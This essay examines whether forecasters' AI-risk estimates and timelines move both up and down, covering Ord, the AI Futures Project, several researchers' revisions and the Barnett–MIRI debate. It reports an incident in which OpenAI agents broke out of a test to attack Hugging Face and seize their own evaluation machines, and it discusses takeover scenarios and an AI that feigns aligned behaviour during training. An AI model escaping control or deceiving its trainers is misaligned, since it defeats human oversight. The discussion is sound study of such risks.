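Ord gave no new numbers. He explained that his estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had moved far enough to need changing. With rounding this coarse, he could have revised his view of AI considerably in either direction and still published the same number. An estimate of 10% would have to fall below about 3% before 1 in 100 became the nearest figure, which takes evidence 3.4 times as likely if catastrophe will be avoided as if it won't. To round to something higher than 1 in 10, it would have to rise above about 32%, which takes evidence 4.2 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

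Ord lowered his estimate of the existential risk from climate change because nearly all of that risk came from extreme warming, which now looks less likely. For forty years, scientists had thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. The IPCC has narrowed that range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, even though the midpoint rose slightly, from 3°C to 3.25°C. Similarly, AI researchers might learn that serious accidents are more likely than they had thought and extinction less likely. Someone who only counted alarming headlines would then wrongly conclude that the estimated risk of extinction had risen.

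Ord also distinguishes between a danger that people have reduced, for example by lowering emissions, and one that turns out to have been smaller all along, for example because scientists now understand the climate better. The concerned forecasters who cited politics in 2023 were responding to a danger they thought people had reduced, while critics who point to well-behaved language models have in mind a danger that was always smaller than estimated.

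Ord describes AI developments that lower the risk and others that raise it. When he wrote his book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that had learned to win and had no information about human values. Language models aren't agents by nature, so the scenario he had focused on doesn't directly apply to them. They are also trained on a vast amount of human writing about right and wrong, so the remaining problem is getting them to be guided by it. He also thought their abilities might level off near the human level because they learn from human text. People worried about AI are accused of ignoring technical points like these. The developments he thought raised the risk were the race that began when Microsoft tried to take the search business from Google, and the dependence of once-cautious laboratories on corporate partners who want products quickly.

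Some of that reassurance no longer applies. Ord expected people to build agents out of language models, and they have. According to Insider.gr, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and investigators later described how hundreds of agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. Anyone who worried less in 2024 because agents were absent now has reason to worry more. Raising a risk estimate on those grounds would only cancel the earlier reassurance, but a critic who had missed that reassurance would count the increase as further evidence that estimates rise more readily than they fall.

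### Dates that moved both ways

Researchers revise timelines far more often than risk estimates. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them in 2026. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland, who had reviewed Carlsmith's report, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In a later 2026 update, the group shortened its timelines slightly again and became somewhat more confident in them because of better modelling and evidence.

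The group opened the first of these updates, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, with "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The first reason it gave for moving to earlier dates was a switch to a newer version of METR's measure of how long a task AI models can complete. The change therefore partly reflects better measurement and only partly new information about AI. The previous move, to later dates, had also come with a change of method, a new forecasting model which the group published at the end of 2025. News articles then discussed how far the group's dates had slipped since *AI 2027*, its detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* with a history of the group's forecasts, which had changed gradually rather than all at once.

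Outsiders can easily misread such a record. To reduce public confusion, the group changed the default settings in its online model from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. Before the 2026 revision, the two men's medians were more than two years apart, so a visitor who checked before and after the switch could have seen the date jump forward even though neither had changed his mind. The scenario's own dates can also mislead. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. Most readers would measure from the publication date, which was later.

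Forecast dates also tend to move later even without reassuring news. Suppose a forecaster thinks the automated coder has the same chance of arriving each year, about 16%, which puts her median four years away. If a year passes and it hasn't arrived, her median is still four years away, so the date has moved a year later. Her probability that it arrives by the original date has fallen from 50% to 41%. She had allowed for this in her original estimate, since a 16% chance of rising to 100% and an 84% chance of falling to 41% average out to about 50%. Conservation of expected evidence applies to that probability but not to the median date, which usually moves later until the coder arrives. A critic who counted the direction of date revisions could therefore mistake an honest forecaster's updates for a bias towards complacency.

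In the AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022, although the forecast date barely changed, from 2061 to 2060.

Other forecasters have not changed their estimates in the same way as the AI Futures Project. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between August 2025 and July 2026. The people forecasting there change over time, so the median, like a survey's, can move even if no individual changes their mind. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, conducted the year GPT-4 was released, researchers expected AI to manage 21 of 32 specific tasks sooner than the previous year's sample had, and 11 later.

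The AI Futures record is better evidence because the same named people made both the earlier and later forecasts. They had published a scenario titled "AI 2027", and the press was watching for them to back away from it. If concern for reputation kept forecasters from revising towards less alarming conclusions, it should have done so here, but they moved their dates later. This counts against the idea that people worried about AI can only revise towards more alarming conclusions.

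Revising forecasts in both directions doesn't show that the revisions were the right size. Overreaction could also explain moving later and then 18 months earlier within a single quarter. To apply Augenblick and Rabin's test, an analyst would need the forecasters' probabilities for a fixed date at every update, and many more updates than there have been. Some of the movement is certainly noise. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one forecaster placed their own views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at the numbers again, moved to slightly longer timelines and admitted that the views "aren't that stable on reflection".

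Timelines are also different from risk estimates. They can affect risk estimates, since less time to prepare may make a catastrophe more likely, and a p(doom) with a deadline has to fall if the AI in question isn't expected until after that deadline. But someone who thinks that superintelligence has a 20% chance of killing everyone whenever it arrives has no reason to change that figure because it will arrive in 2030 instead of 2028. METR's measurements also give forecasters frequent public feedback on their dates, which makes a stubborn forecaster easy to spot. Nothing comparable exists for the probability of catastrophe, so a person could be scrupulous about dates and still be biased about risk. Among the AI Impacts respondents, dates and risk estimates clearly did not move together in 2023.

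## Researchers who publicly raised or lowered their estimates

Some researchers and commentators have announced that they changed their minds about AI risk and explained why. Measuring such a change requires an earlier statement to compare with the later one. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% made headlines in September 2026, but he didn't say what he had thought before. Although the estimate was new to the public, he may have held it for years.

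A low estimate today does not show that someone was once more worried. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, two AI researchers, argue that AI should be easier to control than people or animals because its developers can inspect and alter everything inside it. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote Mechanize's attack on MIRI, is reassured by how language models have behaved so far. Jan Leike and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio both made more hopeful statements in 2026, but such statements are hard to turn into numbers. Geoffrey Hinton's best-known revision, in 2023, was to his timeline. He had expected AI to overtake people in 30 to 50 years or more, and came to think it would happen much sooner.

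The table lists five people who did move, by their own account.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Main reason given | Earlier view on record at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Turner, AI safety researcher | 80–85%, if someone builds human-level AI (late 2021) | 25% (2026) | Mistakes in the case that alignment is very hard | No, he recalled it in 2026 |
| Carl Feynman, AI engineer | Higher, no figure | Lower, no figure | Prominent people opposed building superintelligence | No |
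| Noah Smith, economist | 0.1% for extinction (December 2025) | About 10% for extinction or the collapse of civilisation (early 2026) | AI that can act as well as talk | Yes |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 4% for loss of control within a year (September 2026) | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" for takeover within a year (November 2026) | Rapid recent progress | Yes |
| Timothy Gowers, mathematician | Doubted that AI could want to kill anyone (January 2025) | Very unsure, but urges people to take the risk seriously (October 2026) | Read the replies to his arguments | No, the recording never appeared |

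Three of the five researchers raised their estimates and two lowered them, but the list is too short for the difference to mean much. None of the five gave two figures for exactly the same question, whereas Carlsmith did when he revised his report.

### Alex Turner's fall from above 80%

Turner gave both of his figures to Liron Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. Shapira calls himself a Yudkowskian and hosts the podcast Doom Debates, where he asks guests for their p(doom). Turner discovered LessWrong in 2016, when he searched for Harry Potter fan fiction and found a novel by Yudkowsky. He switched his PhD to alignment in 2018 and became one of the forum's most highly rated writers. In late 2021 he shared most of Yudkowsky's views and put the chance of doom at around 80 or 85% if anyone developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning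 AI that can do most of what people can do.

Early the next year Turner met Pope, who was at the same university and came to his alignment reading group. Pope sent him long documents that seemed far-fetched at first, but the more Turner read, the more he thought Pope had found real confusions in the standard argument that alignment is hard. The two went on to develop shard theory, which holds that training gives an AI many drives that different situations trigger, rather than one goal that governs everything. An AI like that has less reason to treat people as obstacles, because no single aim overrides what it has learned about being helpful. Turner also helped pioneer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by directly adjusting its internal activity. He now says technical alignment has gone "pretty awesome, super awesome."

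Lowering an estimate from 80% to 25% takes evidence that is 12 times as likely if humanity avoids catastrophe as if it doesn't. Starting from 85%, the evidence must be 17 times as likely, which is a lot to get from a few years of research. But Turner attributes the start of his change to errors in the old argument, as Carlsmith did with his own revision, and conservation of expected evidence doesn't limit corrections. Carlsmith decided he had been too calm, and Turner decided he had been too worried. More pairs like this would suggest that the field's mistakes aren't all in one direction.

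The size of the fall is uncertain. Turner was recalling his first figure from about five years earlier, and someone who has broken with a school of thought may exaggerate how completely he once believed it. The first figure was also conditional on AGI and the second may not be, though this matters little if he thinks AGI is likely. If he put the chance of AGI at 90%, an overall estimate of 25% would be equivalent to 28% given AGI.

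He still accepts that a superintelligent AI could kill everyone, and he thinks companies are developing AI too quickly. He resigned from Google DeepMind over a contract with the US military that he says lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Turner's record refutes the claim that nobody's estimate ever comes down. It is weaker evidence about people who still accept Yudkowsky's theory, because Turner's estimate fell as he gave the theory up. A critic could accept that Turner lowered his estimate and still maintain that people who hold the theory don't respond to good news.

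Feynman told Shapira that he lowered his p(doom) because prominent people had signed a statement against building superintelligence, a reason unrelated to the theory. He thought the issue was gaining support as nuclear disarmament had in the 1950s, though he called this very preliminary. Three of the concerned forecasters in the 2023 study gave the same kind of reason.

Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, has described a smaller shift, one too small for most news outlets to report. The notes to the podcast's *Success without Dignity?* (2026) call him "slightly more optimistic about robustly good AI" but also mention serious existential risks.

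### Noah Smith's rise to 10%

Smith, by contrast, raised his estimate. In Shapira's *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, the host reminds him that he gave 0.1% in December 2025 and confirms that he now says about 10%. The first figure was for extinction alone, while the second includes the collapse of civilisation. Smith says he would "maybe" have given collapse 1% before, so the like-for-like rise is about tenfold, as in the title, rather than a hundredfold. To justify a tenfold rise, he would need evidence 11 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Taking the two figures at face value would raise that to 111 times.

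He hardly changed his mind about the danger he had originally been asked about, a superintelligence with alien aims. He still thinks such a machine would have little reason to kill people. He now worries instead about an AI with great ability and no settled purposes of its own, which he compares to a genie. Someone could order it to design and release a virus much deadlier than Covid, and it would obey. He says he had been concentrating on the scenarios that Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom told him to think about, and that those weren't the most likely ones.

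Smith changed his view partly because of new evidence. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, written in February 2026, he revisits a 2023 post in which he argued that language models couldn't destroy humanity because they could only talk. He still thinks that was right about chatbots. But language models can now write and run software with little help, and he expects AI to write most of the code in farm machinery before long. An AI that disabled that code could starve people within weeks.

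Smith's change of view partly corrects an old mistake. He writes that he should have realised that code is just another language, and that he should have thought of the starvation scenario too, since E. M. Forster published a story in 1909 about a society that dies when its machine stops. The virus was not a wholly new danger to him either, because his 2023 post had already considered chatbots that teach terrorists to make bioweapons. Since then, AI had become able to do more of the work by itself.

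The way he arrived at 10% is harder to defend. He asked several leading chatbots for an estimate, and they began at 1.5%. He kept raising considerations that might make them "more doomy" until he had "badgered them up to ten percent", and he couldn't get them much higher. Each consideration may have been a good one, but he argued only one side, so the final answer mostly measures how far the chatbots yield to one-sided argument. He needed to argue both sides to learn anything from the exercise, because the same effort spent on reasons for calm would probably have brought the estimate below 1.5%.

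Smith also looked at a 2023 study in which forecasters' answers clustered around zero and around 10%, and concluded that "we at least better act as if the ten percenters are right". That is a sensible rule for deciding on precautions, but it isn't a reason to believe 10%. If he had no idea which group was right, averaging the two answers would have given him about 5%.

Mood also affected some of these public statements. When readers asked Smith why an earlier post was so gloomy, he explained that his rabbit had been ill. He says his bad mood affected the tone of that post and is separate from his growing worry about catastrophe. Carlsmith's estimate did move with his mood. Mood alone, though, should push estimates down about as often as up.

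### Paul Christiano and the next twelve months

Christiano has published many probabilities, so he should be the easiest person to check. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with no deadline. On 9 September 2026, the day he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board, he put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026) reported the remark under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

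Christiano's estimate may not have changed in the ten weeks after he gave the 4% figure in September, even though it appears to have more than doubled. By ratio, 4% is already more like 10% than like 1%, because it is two and a half times smaller than 10% but four times larger than 1%. In 2023 he had also warned that his numbers were rough enough for him to say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Going from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about 3.9, while going from 4% to 10% multiplies them by 2.7, so by his own description a change of this size could be noise.

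A real increase is plausible too. Christiano explained his thinking to Patel by pointing to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. Constantin also reports that Christiano saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), a series of lectures from the same month, he put the chance of takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast as they can. Half of one third is about 17%, which fits his remark to Patel that racing ahead would make the one-year risk "significantly more than" 10%.

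His estimate of the total risk may not have changed. In 2023 he also put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. That is close to the coin flip of 2026, so his view of the dangers of an unrestrained race seems to be the same. A total of 22% would also be compatible with the 15% he gave in September for the next three years, if he now expects most of the danger to arrive soon. He has clearly revised how soon he expects it. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes him telling Patel that "some hypothetical risk at some point in the future" had become a severe one within 6 to 12 months. thezvi adds that, apart from the timing, he might have described much the same world in 2016.

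Others saw the warning as more of a conversion. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) presented Christiano as a longstanding believer in gradual progress and safe AI who now feared losing control of it in the near term. Both descriptions can be fair, because a person who thinks a danger is real but decades away sounds like an optimist, then like a pessimist once the date comes closer, even if his p(doom) stays the same.

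### After the attack on Hugging Face

Almost everyone who publishes opinions about AI heard about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, so it offers a chance to compare how people with different views responded. Because the attack was bad news, it is a better test of whether optimists raise their estimates than of whether worried people lower theirs.

Christiano took the attack as strong evidence. In his September statement he wrote that training AI agents to maximize reward had long seemed, in theory, to risk making them seek power and hide their actions, and that the recent incidents suggested the danger was "not just a theoretical possibility". In his lectures he argued that the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents ended up in control of the computers running their own evaluation. In his view, the attack differed from a takeover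 attempt in that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. An optimist could reply that those two features are most of what defines a takeover.

According to Gaydio, Hubinger wrote in September that "the risk from present models is low". But he feared superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself, a process he said was happening faster than people at Anthropic had thought. On that view, the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't themselves a danger to humanity's survival, and revising a risk estimate substantially because of them would have been a mistake.

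After the attack at Hugging Face, Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator who spent almost 20 years in finance, put his p(doom) by 2050 at "literally zero". In Shapira's *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan argues that no single AI can take control of the future, because many compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Shapira asked whether he could imagine a far more shocking incident that would change his mind. Narayanan answered that he already expected "way, way crazier things", but that he completely ruled out the death of all humans.

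Someone who expected such news could justify revising an estimate only slightly, but under Bayes' rule no evidence can move an estimate of exactly zero. Barnett and colleagues allege the same fault in MIRI, which holds the opposite opinion to Narayanan's. Narayanan's number also depends on a narrow definition. He gives a 5% chance that by 2050 people will have replaced all human bodies with silicon ones, which some people who state a p(doom) would count as doom.

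The attack could have made some people more hopeful if it frightened governments and companies into acting. Smith had defended this idea before July. His interview with Shapira includes a segment called "Why Incidents of Rogue AI Lower P(Doom)", followed by one about society responding after growing pains. Politicians did respond that autumn, though as much to Hubinger's post as to the incidents. Gaydio reports that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing on the dangers of AI, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

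Christiano was encouraged that other members of OpenAI's board took the problem seriously, but he didn't think the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. His 4% was an all-things-considered estimate, so it already reflected that encouragement.

A single number doesn't show how someone combined the two effects. Suppose a researcher thought there was a 20% chance that AI systems would try to take over and a 50% chance that people would fail to stop them, giving her a p(doom) of 10%. Because of the attack, she raises the first figure to 30%. Because of the reaction to it, she lowers the second to one third. Her p(doom) is still 10%, so a critic would say she had ignored both the bad news and the good news.

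### Identity and social cost

One explanation for why risk estimates might rise more readily than they fall is that worrying about AI becomes part of a person's identity. Her friends and colleagues share the worry, and lowering her estimate would feel like letting them down. If this were the main influence on estimates, people would rarely revise them toward the other side's view, and those who did would usually have changed sides first.

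Turner began to rethink his views in early 2022 and moved against his own side while LessWrong was still central to his life, as it was until about early 2023. But he also gained a new collaborator along with his new view, so he may have found a second community before he left the first. Smith's change was also unexpected, because he was known as an optimist about technology. He raised his estimate while telling Shapira directly that people like Shapira and Yudkowsky had failed completely with policymakers. Smith seems to have accepted the group's conclusion without wanting to join the group.

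The most direct evidence of a personal motive comes from Gowers, who won the Fields Medal (the best-known prize in mathematics), and in his case the motive kept him calm. Climate change had long been what he calls his anxiety of choice. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) admits that part of him had been "actively resisting" thinking about extinction because of what he might then owe to others. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance of AI killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-and-a-half-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He compares this to his refusal to read Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian.

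Eil and Rao found a similar aversion to bad news in the laboratory. An AI safety researcher can't avoid the whole subject as Gowers did, but she could avoid the optimists' arguments.

Complaints about how others treat people who change their minds outnumber documented penalties. Turner says that Yudkowsky was wrong on some points about alignment and hasn't acknowledged it. Turner left LessWrong, but that isn't evidence that anyone there treated him badly. The documented facts of his career suggest that changing his mind did him modest harm at most. He worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for two and a half years after his estimate began to fall, and he left over the military contract. Shapira, who disagrees with him about doom, introduced him as a world-class researcher and praised his principles.

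Shapira welcomed Smith more warmly than Turner. He congratulated Smith on a "massive update", said that prominent intellectuals rarely change their minds about doom, and explained that rationalists like to celebrate it when they do. With Turner, whose estimate had moved at least as far in log-odds, he debated whether the new estimate was right. A host can be expected to enjoy agreement more than disagreement, and one podcast doesn't represent the whole field. But if many colleagues reacted like this, researchers would learn to expect congratulations for revising their estimates in one direction and an argument for revising them in the other.

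Researchers who voice alarm can also face suspicion and criticism from outside the field, which is roughly what Turner reports too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and wrote that AI developers were gambling with everyone's lives. Hubinger then backed him publicly. According to Axios, many people took Hubinger's post for either a public relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's sale of shares. Fortune (2026) complained that Coxon's warning left the most essential question unanswered. Coxon had already resigned, and Hubinger is not known to have lost his job over the post. Christiano's warning came out on the day he joined OpenAI's board.

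In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon complains that many executives and senior researchers choose words that "sound sensible" for the press but express fear in private. This is one person's account of conversations that nobody else can check, though Samuel Marks, a colleague who leads a team at Anthropic, partly supports it. Marks wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026).

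Bensinger suspected the same habit among effective altruists in 2021. If it is common, some apparent increases only reflect researchers becoming more candid. In a group where everyone is worried, the same pressure could work in reverse, and a researcher who had privately become less worried might keep quoting her old estimate.

### People who leave and arguments that nobody writes

Departures can raise a field's average risk estimate even when everyone in it has become less worried. Suppose five AI safety researchers put the risk at 12%, 12%, 12%, 24% and 40%, for an average of 20%. Good news arrives, and each rightly lowers her estimate by a quarter. Their estimates are now 9%, 9%, 9%, 18% and 30%, and the average is 15%. But all five had decided to work on something else if their estimate fell below 10%, so three of them leave. The remaining two average 24%, so a survey of the field would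 show an increase from 20% to 24%.

Arrivals have a similar effect. When someone very worried about AI joins the community, the average estimate rises even though no existing member has changed their mind. Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, just after receiving a Fields Medal, that he was giving up mathematical research for AI safety, both because he no longer saw much future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed and because he was very worried that AI could kill everyone. He has since founded an institute for mathematicians who want to help with AI safety. The institute also recruits people who are less sure of the danger. Gowers agreed to sit on its advisory panel because he didn't know how worried to be.

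Worry also drives people out of some jobs. Coxon was more alarmed than most at Anthropic, so a survey of its staff would have shown a slightly lower average risk estimate after he left. His resignation could also raise the average in the AI safety community if he went to work there.

The people who choose to work on a danger are those who believe in it, but this does not establish that the field's estimates are too high. If people's estimates differ mainly by chance, the field's average will be too high because those who overestimate the danger are more likely to join. The same pattern would appear if some people are better at recognising danger early, since they would also be the first to join, and their higher average would then deserve attention.

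Turner's case shows a limit to this sort of selection. With an estimate of 25%, he still had plenty of reason to work on safety, and he continued to do so. Selection distorts the average when people drop to 1% or 2% and quietly move to other work. Barnett, who now runs an AI company, publishes his reasons for optimism, but most people who leave a subject because it no longer worries them have little reason to write about it.

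This affects which arguments others can read. Suppose there are 40 sound arguments for danger, each of which multiplies a reader's odds of catastrophe by 1.2, and 40 for safety, each of which divides them by 1.2. Together they cancel out, so a reader who starts at 10% should stay there. But suppose worried people do most of the searching and write up 20 of the arguments for danger and 4 of those for safety. A reader who starts at 10%, weighs all 24 correctly and treats them as independent will multiply her odds by 1.2 a net 16 times and finish at 67%. Her mistake is to forget the 36 arguments for safety that nobody was paid, or frightened enough, to look for. However, a true conclusion also tends to have more good arguments in its favour, so an imbalance in the written arguments doesn't prove that the search was biased.

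Gowers thinks of the debate over AI risk as having layers: the arguments that come to mind at once, the common replies to them, and the replies to those replies. His own reasons for not worrying belonged to the first layer, and he found that people had answered them long ago. The number of layers on each side depends partly on who has bothered to write them.

Gowers talked with Yudkowsky for three hours in January 2025 and argued that an AI would have to want something before it could want to kill us. Nobody released the recording. Gowers suspects that his arguments were too basic to interest Yudkowsky, and he also had trouble with the sound. Both are good reasons not to publish, but they still kept one sceptic's case out of the public record.

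### How people get onto the list

Three of the five people in the table are there because they talked to Shapira about their p(doom). His guests include optimists, but he chooses them for a good debate, and many people who have changed their minds will never appear on his show. People whose estimates stayed the same are missing because nobody announces an unchanged estimate. So the table can't show how often people revise their estimates, or what share of revisions go up.

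News coverage also favors alarm, as the headlines show. Shapira titled his episode with Smith with the claim that Smith's p(doom) "just shot up 10x". The title of the episode with Turner gives his p(doom) as 25% but omits that he remembers it being above 80%. A reader who saw only the titles would find one increase and one frightening number, but no decrease. Christiano's comparison of 10% with 1% similarly became "about 10%". Fortune reports that Coxon's warning had more than 150 million views within days, and it's hard to imagine a researcher reaching that audience by announcing that he had become somewhat less worried.

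A survey could get a fairer sample by listing everyone who published a p(doom) before July 2026, not only those who announced a change, and asking them all the same question again.

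## The dispute over whether well-behaved language models should have lowered MIRI's estimate

People who say that AI risk estimates never come down usually have MIRI in mind. For years its staff worked on the theory of how to make a very capable AI pursue the goals its makers intend. In 2024 it shifted its effort to policy and public communication. It announced that it wanted major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believed "nothing less than this" would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

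MIRI's leaders have published few numerical estimates of the risk, all of them high. Soares gave more than 77% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, Yudkowsky says more than 95%, and their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither man seems to have published an estimate before language models arrived, so the figures alone can't show whether or how MIRI's estimate changed. Critics instead examine the reasons MIRI's researchers used to give for expecting disaster, and argue that if one of those reasons has turned out to be wrong, the estimate should have fallen.

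### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote Mechanize's essay, set out the most careful version in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). A cruder version was already going around. According to that one, MIRI had claimed that an AI wouldn't understand what people value, GPT-4 plainly did understand, and so MIRI was wrong. Barnett asks his readers not to attribute this to him. He separates three things that an alignment researcher might want:

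- Understanding: the AI has an accurate picture of what people value, though it might lie about it or keep it to itself.
- Specification: people have an explicit function, which they can consult, that tells them how good or bad any outcome is.
- Caring: the AI acts to bring about the outcomes that this function rates highly.

His argument is about specification, and it has four steps:

1. MIRI's researchers thought that specifying human values would be hard, in addition to the difficulty of making an AI care about them.
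2. GPT-4 comes close to specifying them. If you ask it whether an outcome is good or bad, it answers about as sensibly as an ordinary person. It also generally does what its users mean and not just what they literally typed.
3. One of the two problems is therefore easier than MIRI thought.
4. MIRI's researchers should think alignment easier than they used to, and they have resisted doing so.

Few people dispute the second step as far as it goes. The argument was mostly about the first.

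### What the old texts support

Barnett starts with Yudkowsky's essay on the hidden complexity of wishes. In its example, you want a genie to save your mother from a burning building, so you wish for her to be further from the building's centre, and the genie throws her out. You would have had to specify that you wanted her unharmed, along with a great many other things. In a 2016 paper on value learning, Soares wrote that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. "I claim that as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic," he said. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about.

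MIRI's 2017 technical agenda can support either side. It describes writing out the operators' full intentions for a machine as "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks", which is Barnett's point. But it also warns that a system "intelligent enough to figure out the intended goals" would still need to be built to pursue them, which is MIRI's point. To get round the first problem, it proposes that a system might learn values from examples, just as it can learn to recognise cats even though nobody can write down a rule for doing so. Language models did roughly that. The agenda treated learning values from data as an open research problem and didn't predict that it would fail.

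Judging by these texts, the first step of the argument is mostly right. MIRI described other difficulties too, but it gave specification a lot of space, and anyone who read the genie story or heard the broom talk could fairly conclude that specification was a large part of the danger. Rob Bensinger, replying to a reader who had found the old emphasis confusing, conceded that "we should have been more explicit about the importance of inner alignment", the problem of getting an AI to adopt the goal you give it.

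There was a second surprise, about timing. MIRI's researchers had expected a machine to master ordinary language only shortly before it became superintelligent, which would leave no time to use that mastery for safety work. Barnett quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who accepts that they did not foresee GPT-4's command of language coming so early and calls this "an update to some of our models of AI". (If superintelligence arrives within a few decades of GPT-4, another commenter noted, the original expectation may still turn out to be roughly right.)

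### Understanding and caring

Yudkowsky replied to the post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of, and that anyone whose close reading suggested otherwise had made a mistake. The difficulty, he said, was always getting the right thing into the machine's preferences. Soares also recalled that people had always assumed an AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, "but the hard bit is in making it care." His value-learning paper does warn in its abstract that a machine could understand its designers' intentions and still not act on them.

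Barnett answered that he had never claimed otherwise and had said so in the post. He also objected to how MIRI's defenders were using their old slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. Barnett reads Bensinger's essay of that name as describing a genie that cares intensely about the goal its programmers wrote down, but not about what they meant by it. On that reading, the genie's behavior is a failure of specification, which GPT-4 does provide evidence about.

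Soares's better reply was that answering ethical questions sensibly is not the kind of specification he had meant. A function can match people's judgements on every ordinary dilemma and still go badly wrong when a superintelligence searches all possible futures for the one the function scores highest. Barnett thinks this standard is too high and that MIRI didn't previously hold it. The genie essay is about judgements an ordinary person would make. In a later post calling alignment lethally difficult, Yudkowsky said he wasn't asking for perfection, only for an AI that very probably wouldn't kill everyone.

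Some of the disagreement was about alignment itself rather than history. If GPT-4 does provide a usable function, a programmer could write a very short instruction telling a more powerful AI to ask GPT-4 what is good and do that. One of MIRI's defenders pointed out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. As another commenter replied, the comparison isn't quite fair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. But the defender was right that an accurate adviser is only useful if something makes the AI follow its advice.

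MIRI's side argued that it is much harder to make an AI care about the right things than to make it understand them, because contact with reality corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI with a mistaken idea of chemistry will make bad predictions, and training will fix the mistake, but an AI with the wrong goal can predict just as well as one with the right goal. A critic replied that training corrects whatever the developers choose to penalise, so if half of the examples reward decent conduct, training will discourage bad conduct as strongly as it discourages errors in chemistry.

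The defender then described an AI that its developers are training to make as many diamonds as possible. It has come to want digits of pi instead, but it makes diamonds because it has worked out that its trainers reward this. Training can't distinguish it from an AI that wants diamonds, because the two behave identically during training. This is the main reason people at MIRI think they can learn so little from good behaviour. It also makes their view hard to test. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them, and nobody in the discussion could point to a measurement that would settle the question.

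### How large a fall to expect

Barnett didn't say how far the estimate should have dropped, and the right size of the drop depends heavily on how hard a person thinks the caring problem is. Suppose humanity survives only if people solve both the specification problem and the caring problem. A pessimist gives specification a 50% chance of being solved, and gives caring only a 4% chance even if specification is solved. Her probability of survival is 2%, so her p(doom) is 98%. If GPT-4 then persuades her that specification is completely solved, her probability of survival doubles to 4% and her p(doom) falls to 96%. If she had instead given caring an 80% chance, her p(doom) would have fallen from 60% to 20%.

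Both women have accepted Barnett's argument in full. But if the first describes her estimate in public as "more than 95%", as Yudkowsky does, she has no reason to change that description. In the discussion of the post, Soares said that choosing what an AI should aim for was less than a fifth of the whole problem, so one would expect his estimate to change only slightly. Barnett said that he was unsure how hard the caring problem is and that good evidence about it was lacking.

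One of the replies on MIRI's side described updates in both directions. It called the rise of language models "a small update in favor of alignment success", since readable sentences might end up at the centre of how an AI thinks. But it called deep learning in general "a huge update against alignment success", because nobody can see how such a system works inside. On this view, language models did lower the risk estimate, but deep learning raised it by more. Anyone who holds this view must also accept that the estimate should have dropped if AI had instead been built from parts that people could read. Critics would have more reason to believe this if somebody at MIRI had put numbers on it beforehand.

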